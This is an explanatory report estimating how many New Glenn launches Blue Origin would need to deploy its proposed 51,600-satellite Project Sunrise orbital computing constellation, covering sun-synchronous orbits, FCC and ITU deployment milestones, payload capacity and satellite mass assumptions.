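# Launch capacity needed to deploy Blue Origin's 51,600-satellite Project Sunrise constellation

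## What Blue Origin has asked to launch

Project Sunrise is a proposed constellation, a group of satellites that one operator runs as a single system, for artificial intelligence (AI) computing in orbit. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on March 19, 2026 for authority to launch and operate up to 51,600 satellites. The FCC licenses American satellites because they use radio; rockets need a separate license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). SpaceX's Starlink internet constellation had more than 10,000 satellites when GeekWire covered the application, so Project Sunrise at full size would have about five times as many.

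Whether Blue Origin could launch the whole constellation depends on how many satellites it actually plans to fly, how heavy they are, how soon they must be in orbit and how long they last. The application gives an upper limit on the number of satellites but almost no information about the other three factors.

### The constellation on paper

All the satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. The main text of Blue Origin's *Application* (2026) describes circular orbits 500 to 1,800 km up, tilted 97 to 104 degrees from the equator, with roughly 300 to 1,000 satellites in each orbital plane. An orbital plane is the flat surface that contains an orbit, and many satellites can follow one another in the same plane.

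Dividing 51,600 by those plane sizes gives between 52 and 172 planes. Neighboring planes would sit 5 to 10 km apart in altitude, according to SpaceNews' *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race*. If the planes filled the whole 1,300 km band, with one at each altitude, gaps of 10 km would make 131 planes of about 390 satellites each. Gaps of 5 km would make 261 planes with fewer than 200 satellites each, which is below Blue Origin's own minimum, so the planes cannot be that close together throughout the band. If Blue Origin leaves parts of the band empty, there will be fewer planes with more satellites in each.

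The satellites would exchange data by laser. Blue Origin would route traffic to the ground through other networks, chiefly TeraWave, its own planned constellation of 5,408 communications satellites. The satellites would use radio for tracking and commands, mainly just after launch, at the end of their lives and in emergencies. Blue Origin promises not to interfere with other users of those frequencies and asks for no protection from interference by them. It cites this modest use of spectrum as a reason for the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines.

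Blue Origin also plans several hardware versions of the satellite, with at least three antenna arrangements, so even a published weight for one version might not apply to the whole constellation.

Blue Origin has asked to launch up to 51,600 satellites, but nothing in its application commits it to building them all. A company's fleet can be far smaller than its license allows. In November 2026 the FCC authorized up to a million satellites for Starmind, SpaceX's rival data-center constellation, but Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. A launch count for 51,600 satellites is therefore an estimate of what the full constellation would require, not a forecast of what the company will do.

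### Why the orbits follow the Sun

A data center needs power around the clock, but a satellite in an ordinary low orbit repeatedly passes through the Earth's shadow. At 500 km, each orbit takes about 95 minutes, of which up to 36 can be dark. The operator can add batteries and extra solar panels to charge them, or let expensive chips sit idle for a third of the time. Either option requires launching more mass for each unit of computing. Near-constant sunlight avoids most of that extra mass and is central to Blue Origin's public case that orbiting computers would need no grid electricity or local water supply.

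Sun-synchronous orbits make this possible. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of that bulge slowly rotates the plane of a tilted orbit. At the right tilt, the plane turns a little under one degree a day, or one full turn a year, so it keeps nearly the same angle to the Sun. Without this rotation, the plane would stay fixed relative to the stars, and the lighting would change through the year as the Earth went around the Sun.

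The altitude determines the right tilt. For a circular orbit, the rule is approximately cos *i* = −(*a* / 12,352 km)^3.5, where *i* is the tilt and *a* is the orbit's radius measured from the center of the Earth. This gives 97.4 degrees at 500 km and 103.7 degrees at 1,800 km, which accounts for the 97-to-104-degree range in the application. An orbit tilted exactly 90 degrees would pass over both poles, so all of these orbits are near-polar.

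Blue Origin has chosen a dawn–dusk orbit, a type of sun-synchronous orbit that runs along the line between day and night. The American Astronomical Society (2026), the main organization of professional astronomers in the United States, cites a nominal equator crossing at 06:00 in its comments on the application and says the satellites would be in sunlight for more than 99% of each orbit. By contrast, a low satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator at noon and midnight spends about a third of each orbit in the dark.

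That percentage seems too high for the lowest orbits in the range. Near 500 km, even a satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit spends about 20 minutes of each orbit in Earth's shadow around one of the solstices. From roughly 1,400 km upward, such satellites stay in sunlight all year. The higher orbits are therefore better for computing, but harder to reach and leave.

### How a rocket fills a plane

Blue Origin's large rocket, New Glenn, has two stages and an optional third, and its first stage can land on a platform in the Atlantic, according to the FAA's *Blue Origin New Glenn* page. The first stage, or booster, lifts the rocket through the thick part of the atmosphere. After a few minutes it shuts down, separates and lands on the platform so that Blue Origin can use it again. The second stage, or upper stage, carries the satellites the rest of the way to orbit and releases them. It is not reused,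 so every launch needs a new one.

The satellites on one launch start out bunched together. Operators spread them around the orbital plane by raising them to their final altitude at different times. Lower orbits are faster, so satellites held slightly below that altitude pull ahead of those already raised. This takes time but little fuel.

A satellite at 500 km moves at about 7.6 km per second. Turning it into a plane angled just 10 degrees away takes a change in velocity of about 1.3 km per second, which is a lot for a spacecraft's own thrusters. For most constellations, each launch can therefore serve only one plane, or a few planes that the operator lets drift apart over weeks or months.

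Reaching many orbital planes may be easier for Project Sunrise. If every plane crosses the equator at about 06:00, the planes are nearly parallel and differ mainly in altitude, with the required tilt changing by only about 0.05 degrees for every 10 km of height. One launch could then place satellites in several neighboring planes using a modest amount of extra fuel. Blue Origin has not said that it would launch this way, but the geometry allows it, so the number of planes need not increase the number of launches and is less of a concern than the satellites' mass.

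### What the application leaves out

The application doesn't include enough information to calculate how many launches the constellation would need. Its main text gives no satellite mass, power figure, design life, launch schedule, order of deployment or firm choice of rocket.

| Quantity | In the application's main text | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite mass | Missing | How many satellites fit on one launch |
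| Power per satellite | Missing | The size of the solar panels and radiators, and so much of the mass |
| Design life | Missing | How many replacements Blue Origin must launch each year |
| Rocket | Praise for New Glenn, no commitment | How much each launch can carry |
| Launch schedule | Missing | How many launches a year |
| Order of deployment | Missing | Which altitudes and planes come first |

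Blue Origin says New Glenn's launch capacity makes orbital computing affordable and that the rocket can put 70 metric tons "into orbit." It does not specify which version of New Glenn or which orbit it means. Both affect how much the rocket can carry, and any rocket carries less to a high near-polar orbit than to a low one that runs with the Earth's rotation.

Blue Origin told the FCC that the application has gaps because the satellite design "is currently being matured." FCC staff can return an incomplete application, so the company asked for a waiver of that rule "to the extent necessary." It requested a second waiver to submit a representative sample of its orbits instead of the full set. The company had not yet sent details of the system to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that keeps the global register of satellite frequencies.

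The important missing numbers are probably not in the technical annex. The American Astronomical Society, whose comments also deal with the annex, describes the satellites as of "unspecified but presumably very large size." SpaceNews found that Blue Origin had disclosed little about the satellites beyond their communications and had not discussed how it would launch them.

The worst omission for estimating launch capacity is a formal debris assessment report, which normally lists a spacecraft's mass. The astronomers looked for one and found none. Critics raised the lack of debris documentation for a different reason, and NASA told the FCC that the application showed a "notable absence of an orbital debris mitigation plan" (SatNews, 2026). That is somewhat overstated, since the annex has a section on debris, and Blue Origin says that it has supplied design plans and certifications for now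 and will revise its debris plan as the design firms up.

The satellites' mass is harder to estimate because nobody outside Blue Origin knows how much the fuel needed for disposal will add. The company intends to let most old satellites burn up in the atmosphere, according to the American Astronomical Society. Air drag will bring down a dead satellite from 500 km within years but would take many centuries from 1,800 km, so a satellite at the higher altitude must carry enough fuel to bring itself down.

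So a launch count for Project Sunrise has to start from an assumed satellite mass. If weight limits how many satellites a rocket can carry, satellites twice as heavy need about twice as many launches. The pace of deployment is just as uncertain. In October 2025, Bezos said that orbital data centers would cost less than those on the ground within "the next couple of decades," as quoted by GeekWire. He was talking about the industry's costs, not a launch schedule, but the remark does not seem to suggest urgency.

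### Where the application stands

The FCC accepted the application for filing on April 17, 2026, under file number SAT-LOA-20260310-00118. Acceptance is a preliminary step. In *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), the FCC explained that it had found the listed applications acceptable "upon initial review" and could still return any of them. Acceptance also opened the application to comments, which were mostly hostile.

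NASA objected in early May, citing concerns including collisions with crewed spacecraft and scientific satellites, and the chance that such dense traffic would restrict the launch windows of government missions. The agency said it had filed similar comments on other large constellations (Forrester, 2026, *NASA objects to Blue Origin’s 51,600 satellites*). The astronomers asked the FCC to deny the application, or at least to wait until Blue Origin produced an independently verified study of the constellation's effects on astronomy. SpaceX had already asked the FCC to hold Blue Origin to the same arguments that Amazon, which Bezos founded, had made against SpaceX's own data-center constellation.

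The proposal that bears most directly on launches came from the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space. In *SWF publishes three FCC filings addressing recent applications for orbital data centers* (2026), the foundation says it wants the FCC to defer or deny waivers until applicants supply enough technical detail to judge the risks at full scale. It also recommends authorization in phases, starting with a demonstration and allowing expansion only after the operator meets clear performance benchmarks. Under such terms, Blue Origin would need a handful of launches at first, and the FCC would consider the full constellation of 51,600 satellites later.

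The FCC has not publicly taken up that suggestion for Project Sunrise, and no grant or denial had been made public by early December 2026. Canales reported that when the agency authorized Starmind on November 25, it called the decision the first US authorization of a data-center constellation. So Blue Origin was still waiting then, eight months after it applied.

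## The FCC's deployment deadlines for large constellations

The FCC's long-standing rules would require Blue Origin to have half of its authorized satellites, or 25,800, working in orbit within six years of receiving a license, and all 51,600 within nine. The FCC calls these deadlines milestones. Because the application has no launch schedule, the milestones are the natural starting point for estimating how fast Blue Origin would have to launch.

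These deadlines may not apply to Project Sunrise. Blue Origin has asked the FCC to waive them, and in July 2026 the agency adopted much looser deadlines for many constellations.

### The six- and nine-year rule

The existing rule is section 25.164 of the FCC's regulations (eCFR, *Milestones*, 2026). It applies to satellites that move across the sky as seen from the ground, including all those in low Earth orbit. The percentages are based on the maximum number of satellites on the license, not the number the operator expects to build. A company that wants 10,000 satellites but asks for 51,600 must have 25,800 working by year six to keep its full allowance.

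The FCC's deployment deadlines run from the day it grants the authorization, even if the operator has not yet finished its design, built a factory or found a rocket. If the FCC authorizes a system in several stages, the earliest schedule applies to the whole system, so a later approval does not extend the deadlines.

A satellite counts toward a milestone only after it has reached its authorized orbit and the operator has tested it there and found that it works as the license requires. Satellites need time to climb from the altitude where the rocket releases them and to be tested, so the last useful launch has to come some weeks or months before the deadline. Replacements for satellites already in the constellation don't count toward the first milestone, so any launches that carry them are in addition to those needed to reach 25,800 satellites. After the deadline, the operator has 15 days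 to certify that it met the milestone or tell the FCC that it did not.

### What a late operator loses

An operator must also post a surety bond, a financial guarantee that pays the US Treasury if the operator misses the first milestone or gives up its license before meeting it. The bond is due within 30 days of the grant. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the July order that rewrites these rules, gives the existing formula:

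*A* = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × *D* / 2,192

Here *A* is the bond amount and *D* is the number of days since the grant, capped at 2,192 (six years). The amount starts at $1 million, grows by about $1,800 a day and stops at $5 million. The FCC releases the bond when the operator reaches 50% deployment.

The bond formula does not depend on the size of the constellation. For Project Sunrise, $5 million is about $194 for each of the 25,800 satellites it would have to deploy by year six, which is trivial next to the cost of building and launching a satellite. The bond may deter a startup with no money, but it seems unlikely to change Blue Origin's plans.

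The serious penalty for missing a deployment milestone is a cap on the license. The FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), a decision about Amazon's internet constellation, explains the rules. If an operator misses the first milestone, it forfeits its bond and the FCC cuts its authorization to the number of satellites then in orbit and operating. An operator with no working satellites at that deadline loses the whole license. If an operator meets the first milestone but misses the second, the FCC cuts the authorization in the same way, but the bond is no longer at stake.

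If Blue Origin had only 10,000 satellites working after six years, it could keep those and replace them with technically identical ones, but it would lose permission for the other 41,600. If it met the six-year milestone but had only 40,000 working after nine years, it would lose permission for the other 11,600.

A capped operator can apply again for the satellites it lost. Doing so would hurt most constellations, because a new application ranks behind earlier ones for spectrum priority. Blue Origin would have less to lose because it has asked for no protection from interference, but it would still face another review and another round of objections.

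An operator can also avoid the cap if the FCC extends a milestone or waives the rule. The FCC can grant an extension if the operator shows that unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control caused the delay, or that "unique and overriding public interest concerns" justify more time. It can also waive the rule, which means not applying it in a particular case, and it granted Amazon a partial waiver in June 2026.

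### Why the deadlines exist

Milestones are meant to stop companies from "warehousing" spectrum and orbits, which means holding rights they do not use. Other operators have to plan around a licensed constellation even if most of it never flies. The FCC's definition of warehousing covers companies that never intended to build and those that are not fully committed. It also covers companies that accept a license in good faith and later find that they cannot deliver, which could happen because of a shortage of rockets.

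The FCC used to check for warehousing much earlier. Under an older rule for constellations licensed from September 2003, an operator had to sign a binding construction contract within one year, complete its critical design review within two, and start building its first satellite within two and a half. The agency later dropped those steps. The FCC's *Milestones* (2017), the version in force in October 2017, required only that the operator launch the whole constellation within six years.

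That rule was demanding for a company with thousands of satellites to launch. The present version replaced it in December 2017. It still gives operators six years to deploy the first half of a constellation, but allows three more for the second half. Operators also no longer have to meet any construction milestone before the sixth year.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the bond shrank as an operator met its milestones. In 2015 the FCC switched to the present formula, under which the bond grows with time. The agency has since concluded that this was at least partly a mistake. A small initial bond makes it cheap to file a speculative application, and in the FCC's experience the later increases did little to persuade operators to give up licenses they weren't using.

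### The pace for 51,600 satellites

An operator that only just meets both milestones launches half of its constellation in six years and the other half in the next three, so its yearly launch rate must double after the first deadline. For Project Sunrise, the rate would rise from 4,300 satellites a year to 8,600.

No company with an unfinished satellite design can start launching on the day it gets its license. If Blue Origin could, it would avoid the jump by launching about 5,730 satellites every year, and it would have 34,400 in orbit by year six, well over the requirement.

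If Blue Origin spent the first three years on design, testing and factories, it would have to launch 8,600 satellites a year in years four to six to meet the first milestone. It could then finish on time at the same rate.

A launch rate that climbs steadily from zero is probably more realistic. To reach 25,800 satellites by year six, the annual rate would have to grow by about 1,430 satellites each year, reaching 8,600 a year at the first deadline. If that growth continued, Blue Origin would complete the constellation about six months before the second deadline. The six-year milestone is therefore harder to meet for an operator that starts slowly and speeds up, even though the average rate is higher afterward.

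### The international schedule

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets separate milestones in Resolution 35. An operator must first bring its frequencies into use within seven years, which it can do by operating one satellite for 90 days. After those seven years, it has two years to deploy 10% of the constellation, five to deploy 50% and seven to deploy all of it, for a total of 14 years.

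The ITU counts the first seven years from the date it receives the operator's frequency filing, so its deployment period and the FCC's can start on different dates. Resolution 35 also applies only to certain radio services and frequency bands. It would not apply to Project Sunrise's laser links, and its coverage of the radio links would depend on the frequencies in a filing that Blue Origin had not yet made when it applied to the FCC.

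The ITU's penalties are milder than the FCC's. An operator that misses the 10% milestone keeps rights for ten times the number of satellites it has deployed, so one with 5,000 of 51,600 satellites in orbit would keep rights for 50,000. An operator that misses the 50% milestone keeps rights for twice the number it has deployed. The ITU cuts the system to the number of satellites in orbit only at the final milestone.

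### The new rules of July 2026

The FCC proposed the overhaul in October 2025 in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2025). The commissioners adopted the final order on July 22, 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The order replaces the existing satellite rules, Part 25, with a new set called Part 100.

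Under Part 100, an operator's milestones depend on whether it joins an optional processing round, a window in which the FCC considers applications for the same frequencies together. Operators that join gain priority over systems from later rounds and keep the six- and nine-year milestones. The others get 14 years, on a schedule that the FCC copied from the ITU but counts from the date of the grant.

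| Years after the grant | Part 25, or Part 100 in a processing round | Part 100 outside a processing round |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25,800 satellites | No milestone |
| 7 | No milestone | 1 satellite |
| 9 | 51,600 satellites | 5,160 satellites |
| 12 | No milestone | 25,800 satellites |
| 14 | No milestone | 51,600 satellites |

Under the longer schedule, Blue Origin could launch evenly for 14 years at about 3,690 satellites a year, roughly a third fewer than an even pace over nine years would require. The company could also leave most launches until later, because it would need to deploy only a tenth of the constellation by year nine.

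Waiting that long would be risky, though. An operator that only just met each milestone would have to launch 6,880 satellites a year between years 9 and 12, then 12,900 a year in the last two years. That final rate is 50% higher than the 8,600 a year in the last stretch of the old schedule.

The FCC also kept its own penalty for missing a milestone. Amazon had asked it to copy the ITU's sliding scale along with the dates, but the agency preferred what it called a clear and predictable rule. If Blue Origin had 5,000 satellites at year nine, 160 short of the milestone, the FCC would cap it at 5,000. In its explanation, the FCC applies the same cap at the 10%, 50% and 100% milestones, but the rule's termination clause lists only the first two, which looks like a drafting error.

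Operators outside a processing round will not have to post a bond. Those inside one must post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as they deploy satellites and reaches zero at 90% of the constellation. For 51,600 satellites, the bond would fall by about $215 with each satellite deployed and reach zero at 46,440. If an operator in a round misses the 50% milestone but has at least one working satellite, it also avoids the cap. It moves to a later round, with lower priority, and can keep launching. The cap applies again at year nine, and from then on the operator must keep at least half of its authorized number of satellites working or lose permission for those not yet in orbit.

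Viasat, a satellite internet company, objected to the 14-year schedule. It argued that longer deadlines would encourage applicants to request far more satellites than they could deploy, and that smaller systems would then have to make room for constellations that might never exist. The FCC replied that operators outside a processing round have no priority and so can do less harm, and that annual regulatory fees discourage them from holding licenses they don't use.

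That answer is reasonable for spectrum but weaker for a constellation like Project Sunrise, which would use little spectrum and take up a lot of room in popular orbits. The FCC's definition of warehousing includes orbits, but its reply to Viasat dealt only with spectrum.

Blue Origin supported the switch to the ITU's dates. It also suggested that if the FCC dropped the bond, the agency should look at other evidence that an applicant could build its system, such as funding documents or contracts. The FCC did not adopt that as a new requirement, saying only that it had other ways to check an applicant's qualifications.

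Amazon asked the FCC to name launch availability as a factor it could consider when an operator requests more time. The FCC declined to consider the request because it was not part of the proposal. It kept the existing test for extensions, so a launch shortage does not automatically justify one.

### Which deadlines Project Sunrise would face

The order sets no effective date and leaves the FCC's Space Bureau to announce one. On August 13, the eCFR's *Applications and Licenses* (2026) still contained the old rules, with a notice that changes were coming. If the FCC decides a pending application before Part 100 takes effect, the six- and nine-year milestones apply unless it waives them. If it decides afterward, it will seek to use the new review process.

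Under the new rules, Project Sunrise would probably fall outside a processing round, since Blue Origin has not asked for the protection a round provides. It would then have 14 years to deploy and would not have to post a bond, even without a waiver.

A license granted under the old rules might still end up with the new milestones. The FCC will generally let existing licensees switch if they were licensed outside a processing round and have met their deadlines so far. This general offer excludes companies whose licenses came with a waiver of the processing-round rules, so whether Blue Origin qualifies would depend on the wording of any license it receives.

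Part 100 also allows the FCC to grant a license before an applicant has finished its plan for avoiding orbital debris, which could suit a company whose satellite design is still changing. The operator must then supply the plan at least six months before attaching any satellite to a rocket. But the milestones run from the date of the conditional grant, so if Blue Origin got an early license, the time it spent finishing its design would count against its deployment deadlines.

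## How many satellites one New Glenn could carry

To find how many launches Blue Origin has to plan, we divide the FCC's satellite count by the batch size, which is the number of satellites on one launch.

The number of satellites one New Glenn could carry depends on how much weight the rocket can lift, how much room its nose cone (the payload fairing) has, and how hard the target orbit is to reach. Blue Origin's headline figures for New Glenn cover only the weight it can lift, and they are for an orbit that is easier to reach than any in Project Sunrise.

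### What 45 tonnes to low orbit means

Blue Origin has flown only the 7×2 version of New Glenn, which has seven engines on the booster and two on the upper stage. A larger version, the 9×4, has nine and four engines and is still in development. The company quotes a capacity of 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit for the 7×2 and more than 70 tonnes for the 9×4. The 70-tonne figure in Blue Origin's application to the FCC therefore matches the 9×4.

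Blue Origin's *New Glenn Payload User's Guide* (2018) specifies that the 45-tonne figure applies to a circular orbit at least 200 km up and tilted 51.6 degrees. Air drag would soon bring down a satellite left at 200 km, so operators have to go higher. The 45 tonnes also include the dispenser, the frame that holds the satellites during the climb and then releases them. For dozens of satellites, that frame could weigh a few tonnes.

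Blue Origin wrote the guide more than six years before the first flight and called its numbers design targets. It planned to carry less on early flights, holding some performance in reserve to make sure it could recover the booster, and to make that reserve available for cargo as it gained experience. The stronger of its two standard adapters, which connect the cargo to the rocket, supports 37.2 tonnes. Customers with a heavier load have to request a non-standard arrangement.

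More powerful engines could increase New Glenn's capacity. In 2018 Blue Origin expected the booster's seven engines to produce about 17 meganewtons of thrust at liftoff, and it now plans an upgraded engine that would raise the total to about 22. But it still quotes 45 tonnes for the 7×2, so that remains the best starting point.

### What a high sun-synchronous orbit costs

New Glenn's payload capacity to sun-synchronous orbit has to be estimated, because Blue Origin's guide gives no figure for it and the field is blank in Space Launch Now's database entry, *New Glenn*. ULA's (2023) user guide for the competing Vulcan rocket does include a section on sun-synchronous performance.

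Some of the loss comes from the Earth's rotation. Cape Canaveral moves east at about 410 meters per second, which gives a rocket bound for an orbit tilted 51.6 degrees a boost of about 280 meters per second. Sun-synchronous orbits run slightly westward, so a rocket heading for one instead needs about 70 meters per second extra to counter the rotation. The difference between the two is about 350 meters per second. Launching from Vandenberg in California, where Blue Origin plans to fly its high-inclination missions, would hardly change it.

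Climbing from a 200 km orbit to 500 km takes about 170 meters per second of additional delta-v, and climbing to 1,800 km instead takes about 800.

The rocket equation converts these speeds into payload:

*m* = *m*₀ × e^(−Δ*v* / *v*ₑ)

Here *m*₀ is the mass that reaches the 200 km orbit, *m* is the mass that reaches the target orbit, Δ*v* is the extra speed needed to get there, and *v*ₑ is the engine's exhaust speed, about 4.36 km per second for New Glenn's upper stage. If the empty upper stage weighs 20 tonnes, which is a guess, then adding 45 tonnes of payload makes *m*₀ 65 tonnes. Subtracting the stage's mass from *m* leaves about 38 tonnes of payload at 500 km, 33 at 1,150 km (the middle of Project Sunrise's range) and 29 at 1,800 km.

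These estimates are probably a few tonnes too high. The formula replaces each tonne of cargo removed with a tonne of fuel, but the stage's tanks are already full at liftoff. The guess for the empty stage's mass matters less, since changing it by five tonnes either way changes the estimates by only about one tonne.

SpaceX's Starlink launches suggest that the formula is about right. In July 2022, SpaceX was launching 53 satellites at a time from Florida into orbits tilted about 53 degrees, but only 46 of the same type from California into near-polar orbits at a similar height, a loss of 13%. For New Glenn, the formula gives a loss of 11% from the change in direction alone.

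Blue Origin could avoid much of the payload loss from launching to a higher orbit by releasing the satellites low and letting them climb on electric thrusters. These push very gently but use little propellant, and a data-center satellite has plenty of electricity to run them. To climb from 400 km to 1,800 km, a two-tonne satellite with a thruster exhaust speed of 15 km per second would use about 90 kg of propellant, or 4.5% of its mass.

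One drawback is that the climb could take months, during which expensive chips might sit idle. Another is that large solar panels create a lot of drag at low altitude, so the satellites can't be released too low. But if Blue Origin launched this way, a mature 7×2 might deliver 35 tonnes or more of satellites for any of the planned orbits.

### How heavy a data-center satellite might be

The best available guide to the satellites' mass is AI1, the satellite SpaceX has designed for its Starmind constellation. SpaceX's Starmind page lists a computing payload of 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average, and an efficiency of 70 kilowatts per ton for the whole vehicle. Dividing the peak power by the efficiency gives a mass of about 2.1 tonnes, and using the average power gives about 1.7.

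Two tonnes is light for that much power. A good spacecraft solar array produces roughly 100 watts per kilogram, so the arrays alone would weigh 1.5 tonnes, leaving about 600 kg for the radiators, chips, structure, lasers, thrusters and fuel. SpaceX may manage it with better arrays. TechSpot reports that AI1 uses arrays and thermal systems from Starlink V3, SpaceX's next internet satellite, and SpaceX has refined its designs over thousands of earlier satellites. Blue Origin has no comparable experience, so its first satellites could easily be heavier for the same power.

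The design target may also be changing. Musk has raised AI1's peak power to 250 kilowatts, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, a post on a retailer's blog. At 70 kilowatts per ton, that version would weigh about 3.6 tonnes.

Smaller satellites are possible. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a demonstration satellite that weighed about 60 kg and carried a single Nvidia data-center chip. But a fleet of 51,600 satellites that size would provide little computing for the effort involved. A more useful comparison may come from Google, which has booked a New Glenn launch for its own orbital computing project, Suncatcher, as Jewett reports in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (2026). That flight should show how many AI satellites the rocket can carry to a sun-synchronous orbit.

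Most plausible satellite designs weigh between half a tonne and five tonnes. At SpaceX's computing power per tonne, a half-tonne satellite would have 35 kilowatts and a five-tonne satellite would have 350 kilowatts. The full constellation would then have about 1.8 gigawatts with half-tonne satellites or 18 gigawatts with five-tonne ones.

Making each satellite smaller doesn't by itself reduce the number of launches needed for a fixed amount of computing. At 70 kilowatts per tonne, a six-gigawatt constellation weighs about 86,000 tonnes whether it has 20,000 satellites or 50,000. The number of launches falls only if Blue Origin accepts less computing or gets more of it from each tonne.

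### Solar panels, radiators and the nose cone

According to Quartz (2026), Musk described SpaceX's satellite as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator" and some laser links. Solar cells and radiators both need surface area in direct proportion to the power.

Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter. If a solar array turns 18% of that into usable electricity, after allowing for gaps and losses, it produces about 250 watts per square meter. At that rate, a 150-kilowatt satellite needs 600 square meters of panels, more than the area of two tennis courts.

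Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which a satellite can shed only by radiating it into space. TechSpot reports that AI1 has up to 110 square meters of fold-out radiators with liquid pumped through them. At full power, each square meter has to shed about 1.4 kilowatts. By the standard formula for heat radiation, a panel that radiates from both faces would need to run at about 65 to 70 degrees Celsius.

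Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because the heat they give off rises with the fourth power of their absolute temperature. Raising that temperature by 10% lets a radiator shed 46% more heat. But the radiator has to stay cooler than the chips, and chips become unreliable when they get too hot, so designers can't raise the radiator's temperature very much.

AI1 measures 70 m by 20 m in orbit, so it has to fold to fit inside a rocket. The James Webb Space Telescope, which has a sunshield 21 m across, traveled folded "like origami" inside an Ariane 5, according to Scientific American's *Blue Origin’s New Glenn Rocket Finally Takes Flight*. But Webb had the rocket to itself, while Project Sunrise would need to pack many satellites together, cheaply, thousands of times.

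New Glenn is well suited to bulky cargo. Its nose cone is 7 m wide and, according to Blue Origin's *Project Kuiper*, has twice the volume of those in the 5 m class. A rough guess at the usable space is a cylinder 6 m wide and 12 m tall, or about 340 cubic meters. If the rocket can lift 15 two-tonne satellites, each has to fold into less than 23 cubic meters.

Whether New Glenn has room for as many satellites as it can lift depends mostly on how thin the folded solar panels are. At 3 cm per layer, each satellite's 600 square meters of stiff panels would take up 18 cubic meters. Radiators 5 cm thick would add 5.5 cubic meters, and the computers and satellite body might add 3. At 26.5 cubic meters each, only 12 satellites would fit, and the rocket would have lifting capacity to spare. Flexible panels that pack to 1 cm per layer would reduce the total to 14.5 cubic meters per satellite. The rocket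 would then have room for 23, and weight would again be the limit.

Even these estimates overstate how many satellites would fit, because flat panels leave gaps when stacked in a round space. The 9×4 would not clearly solve the problem either. Its planned 8.7 m-wide nose cone would have about 54% more floor area than the 7×2's, but the rocket's lifting capacity would be at least 56% higher. Each satellite would have more room only if the nose cone were also taller.

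These shapes are still unsettled, and SpaceX has already changed its own. ISS Tracker's *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites* describes an earlier illustration of a 100-kilowatt satellite that was more than 170 m long and had a radiator of about 100 square meters. AI1 has 50% more power and is less than half as long.

### What Amazon expects to fit on board

The best evidence of what New Glenn can carry in practice is Amazon's plan to put 48 satellites from its Leo internet constellation, formerly called Kuiper, on each of its initial New Glenn flights. The 48 satellites weigh about 27 tonnes in total, or roughly 560 kg each. No Leo satellites have flown on New Glenn yet.

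Those 27 tonnes are 60% of the quoted 45. Amazon says the nose cone has room for more satellites, so space isn't the limit, and it expects to add them as Blue Origin improves the rocket's performance. The lower load fits the 2018 guide's warning about early flights. It is still much larger than what Amazon can put on other rockets: 40 satellites on early flights of Vulcan, 32 on Ariane 64 and 29 on Atlas V.

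Amazon (2026) puts the 9×4's capacity at more than 70 first-generation satellites or their equivalent. Seventy would weigh about 39 tonnes, which is again far below the headline capacity of 70 tonnes. "More than 70" is a minimum, and some of the gap must come from the weight of the dispenser and from flying to a higher orbit than the one used for the headline figure. Even so, Amazon had just signed for 120 New Glenn launches and had good reason to advertise a large number, which suggests that the real limit is probably not much higher than 70.

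Amazon's orbits are also easier to reach than Project Sunrise's. If New Glenn's loads shrank by the same 13% as Starlink's do for near-polar orbits, Amazon's loads would fall to about 23 tonnes on an early 7×2, enough for 11 two-tonne satellites, and 34 tonnes on a 9×4, enough for 17.

Amazon is already planning fewer satellites per launch because its satellites are getting heavier. Its 120 new launches are to carry more than 5,000 satellites, including a larger second generation, or about 42 per launch. That is fewer than the 48 on the first flights, even though more than half of the new launches will use the bigger rocket.

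### Launches for the full constellation

The table below uses round numbers for the total mass of satellites New Glenn can deliver, not counting the dispenser. Thirty tonnes is roughly what a mature 7×2 could take to the middle of Project Sunrise's altitude range. Fifty tonnes is an optimistic figure for the 9×4. All the masses are assumptions, and none comes from Blue Origin.

| Satellite mass (assumption) | Batch with 30 usable tonnes | Launches for 51,600 satellites | Batch with 50 usable tonnes | Launches for 51,600 satellites |
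|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 tonnes | 60 | 860 | 100 | 516 |
| 1 tonne | 30 | 1,720 | 50 | 1,032 |
| 2 tonnes | 15 | 3,440 | 25 | 2,064 |
| 5 tonnes | 6 | 8,600 | 10 | 5,160 |

These totals assume that every rocket leaves full and every launch succeeds. They include no spares and no replacements for satellites that wear out.

The two-tonne row is the most useful because it is based on a published design for the same job. It gives 3,440 launches on the 7×2 or 2,064 on the 9×4. With Amazon's loads instead of the round numbers, the totals would be about 4,700 on an early 7×2 and 3,000 on a 9×4. The 30-tonne column may therefore be the better guide even for the larger rocket, at least until Blue Origin shows the rocket can carry more.

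If the satellites fill the available space before reaching the rocket's mass limit, as in the example with stiff panels, a 7×2 would carry 12 per launch, and the constellation would need 4,300 launches. If they packed well and raised themselves from a low orbit, a 7×2 with 36 usable tonnes could carry 18, reducing the total to about 2,870 launches.

In the half-tonne row, Blue Origin could deploy all 51,600 satellites in under a thousand launches. But satellites that light would be about the size of Amazon's first generation, with perhaps a quarter of AI1's computing power, so the finished constellation would be a much smaller data center.

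### Filling the planes

One launch would normally fill only a small part of one of the constellation's 52 to 172 orbital planes. If each launch carries 15 satellites, a plane of 300 takes 20 launches and a plane of 1,000 takes 67. Only very light satellites would greatly reduce these numbers. With 100 satellites per launch, a plane of 300 would take three launches.

If each launch served only one orbital plane, Blue Origin could need more launches, because a plane's satellites may not divide evenly into full loads. A plane of 1,000 satellites, for example, needs 66 full launches of 15 and one more for the last 10. At most one launch per plane would be partly empty, or 172 launches across the constellation. For two-tonne satellites on the 7×2, that is no more than 5% of the total.

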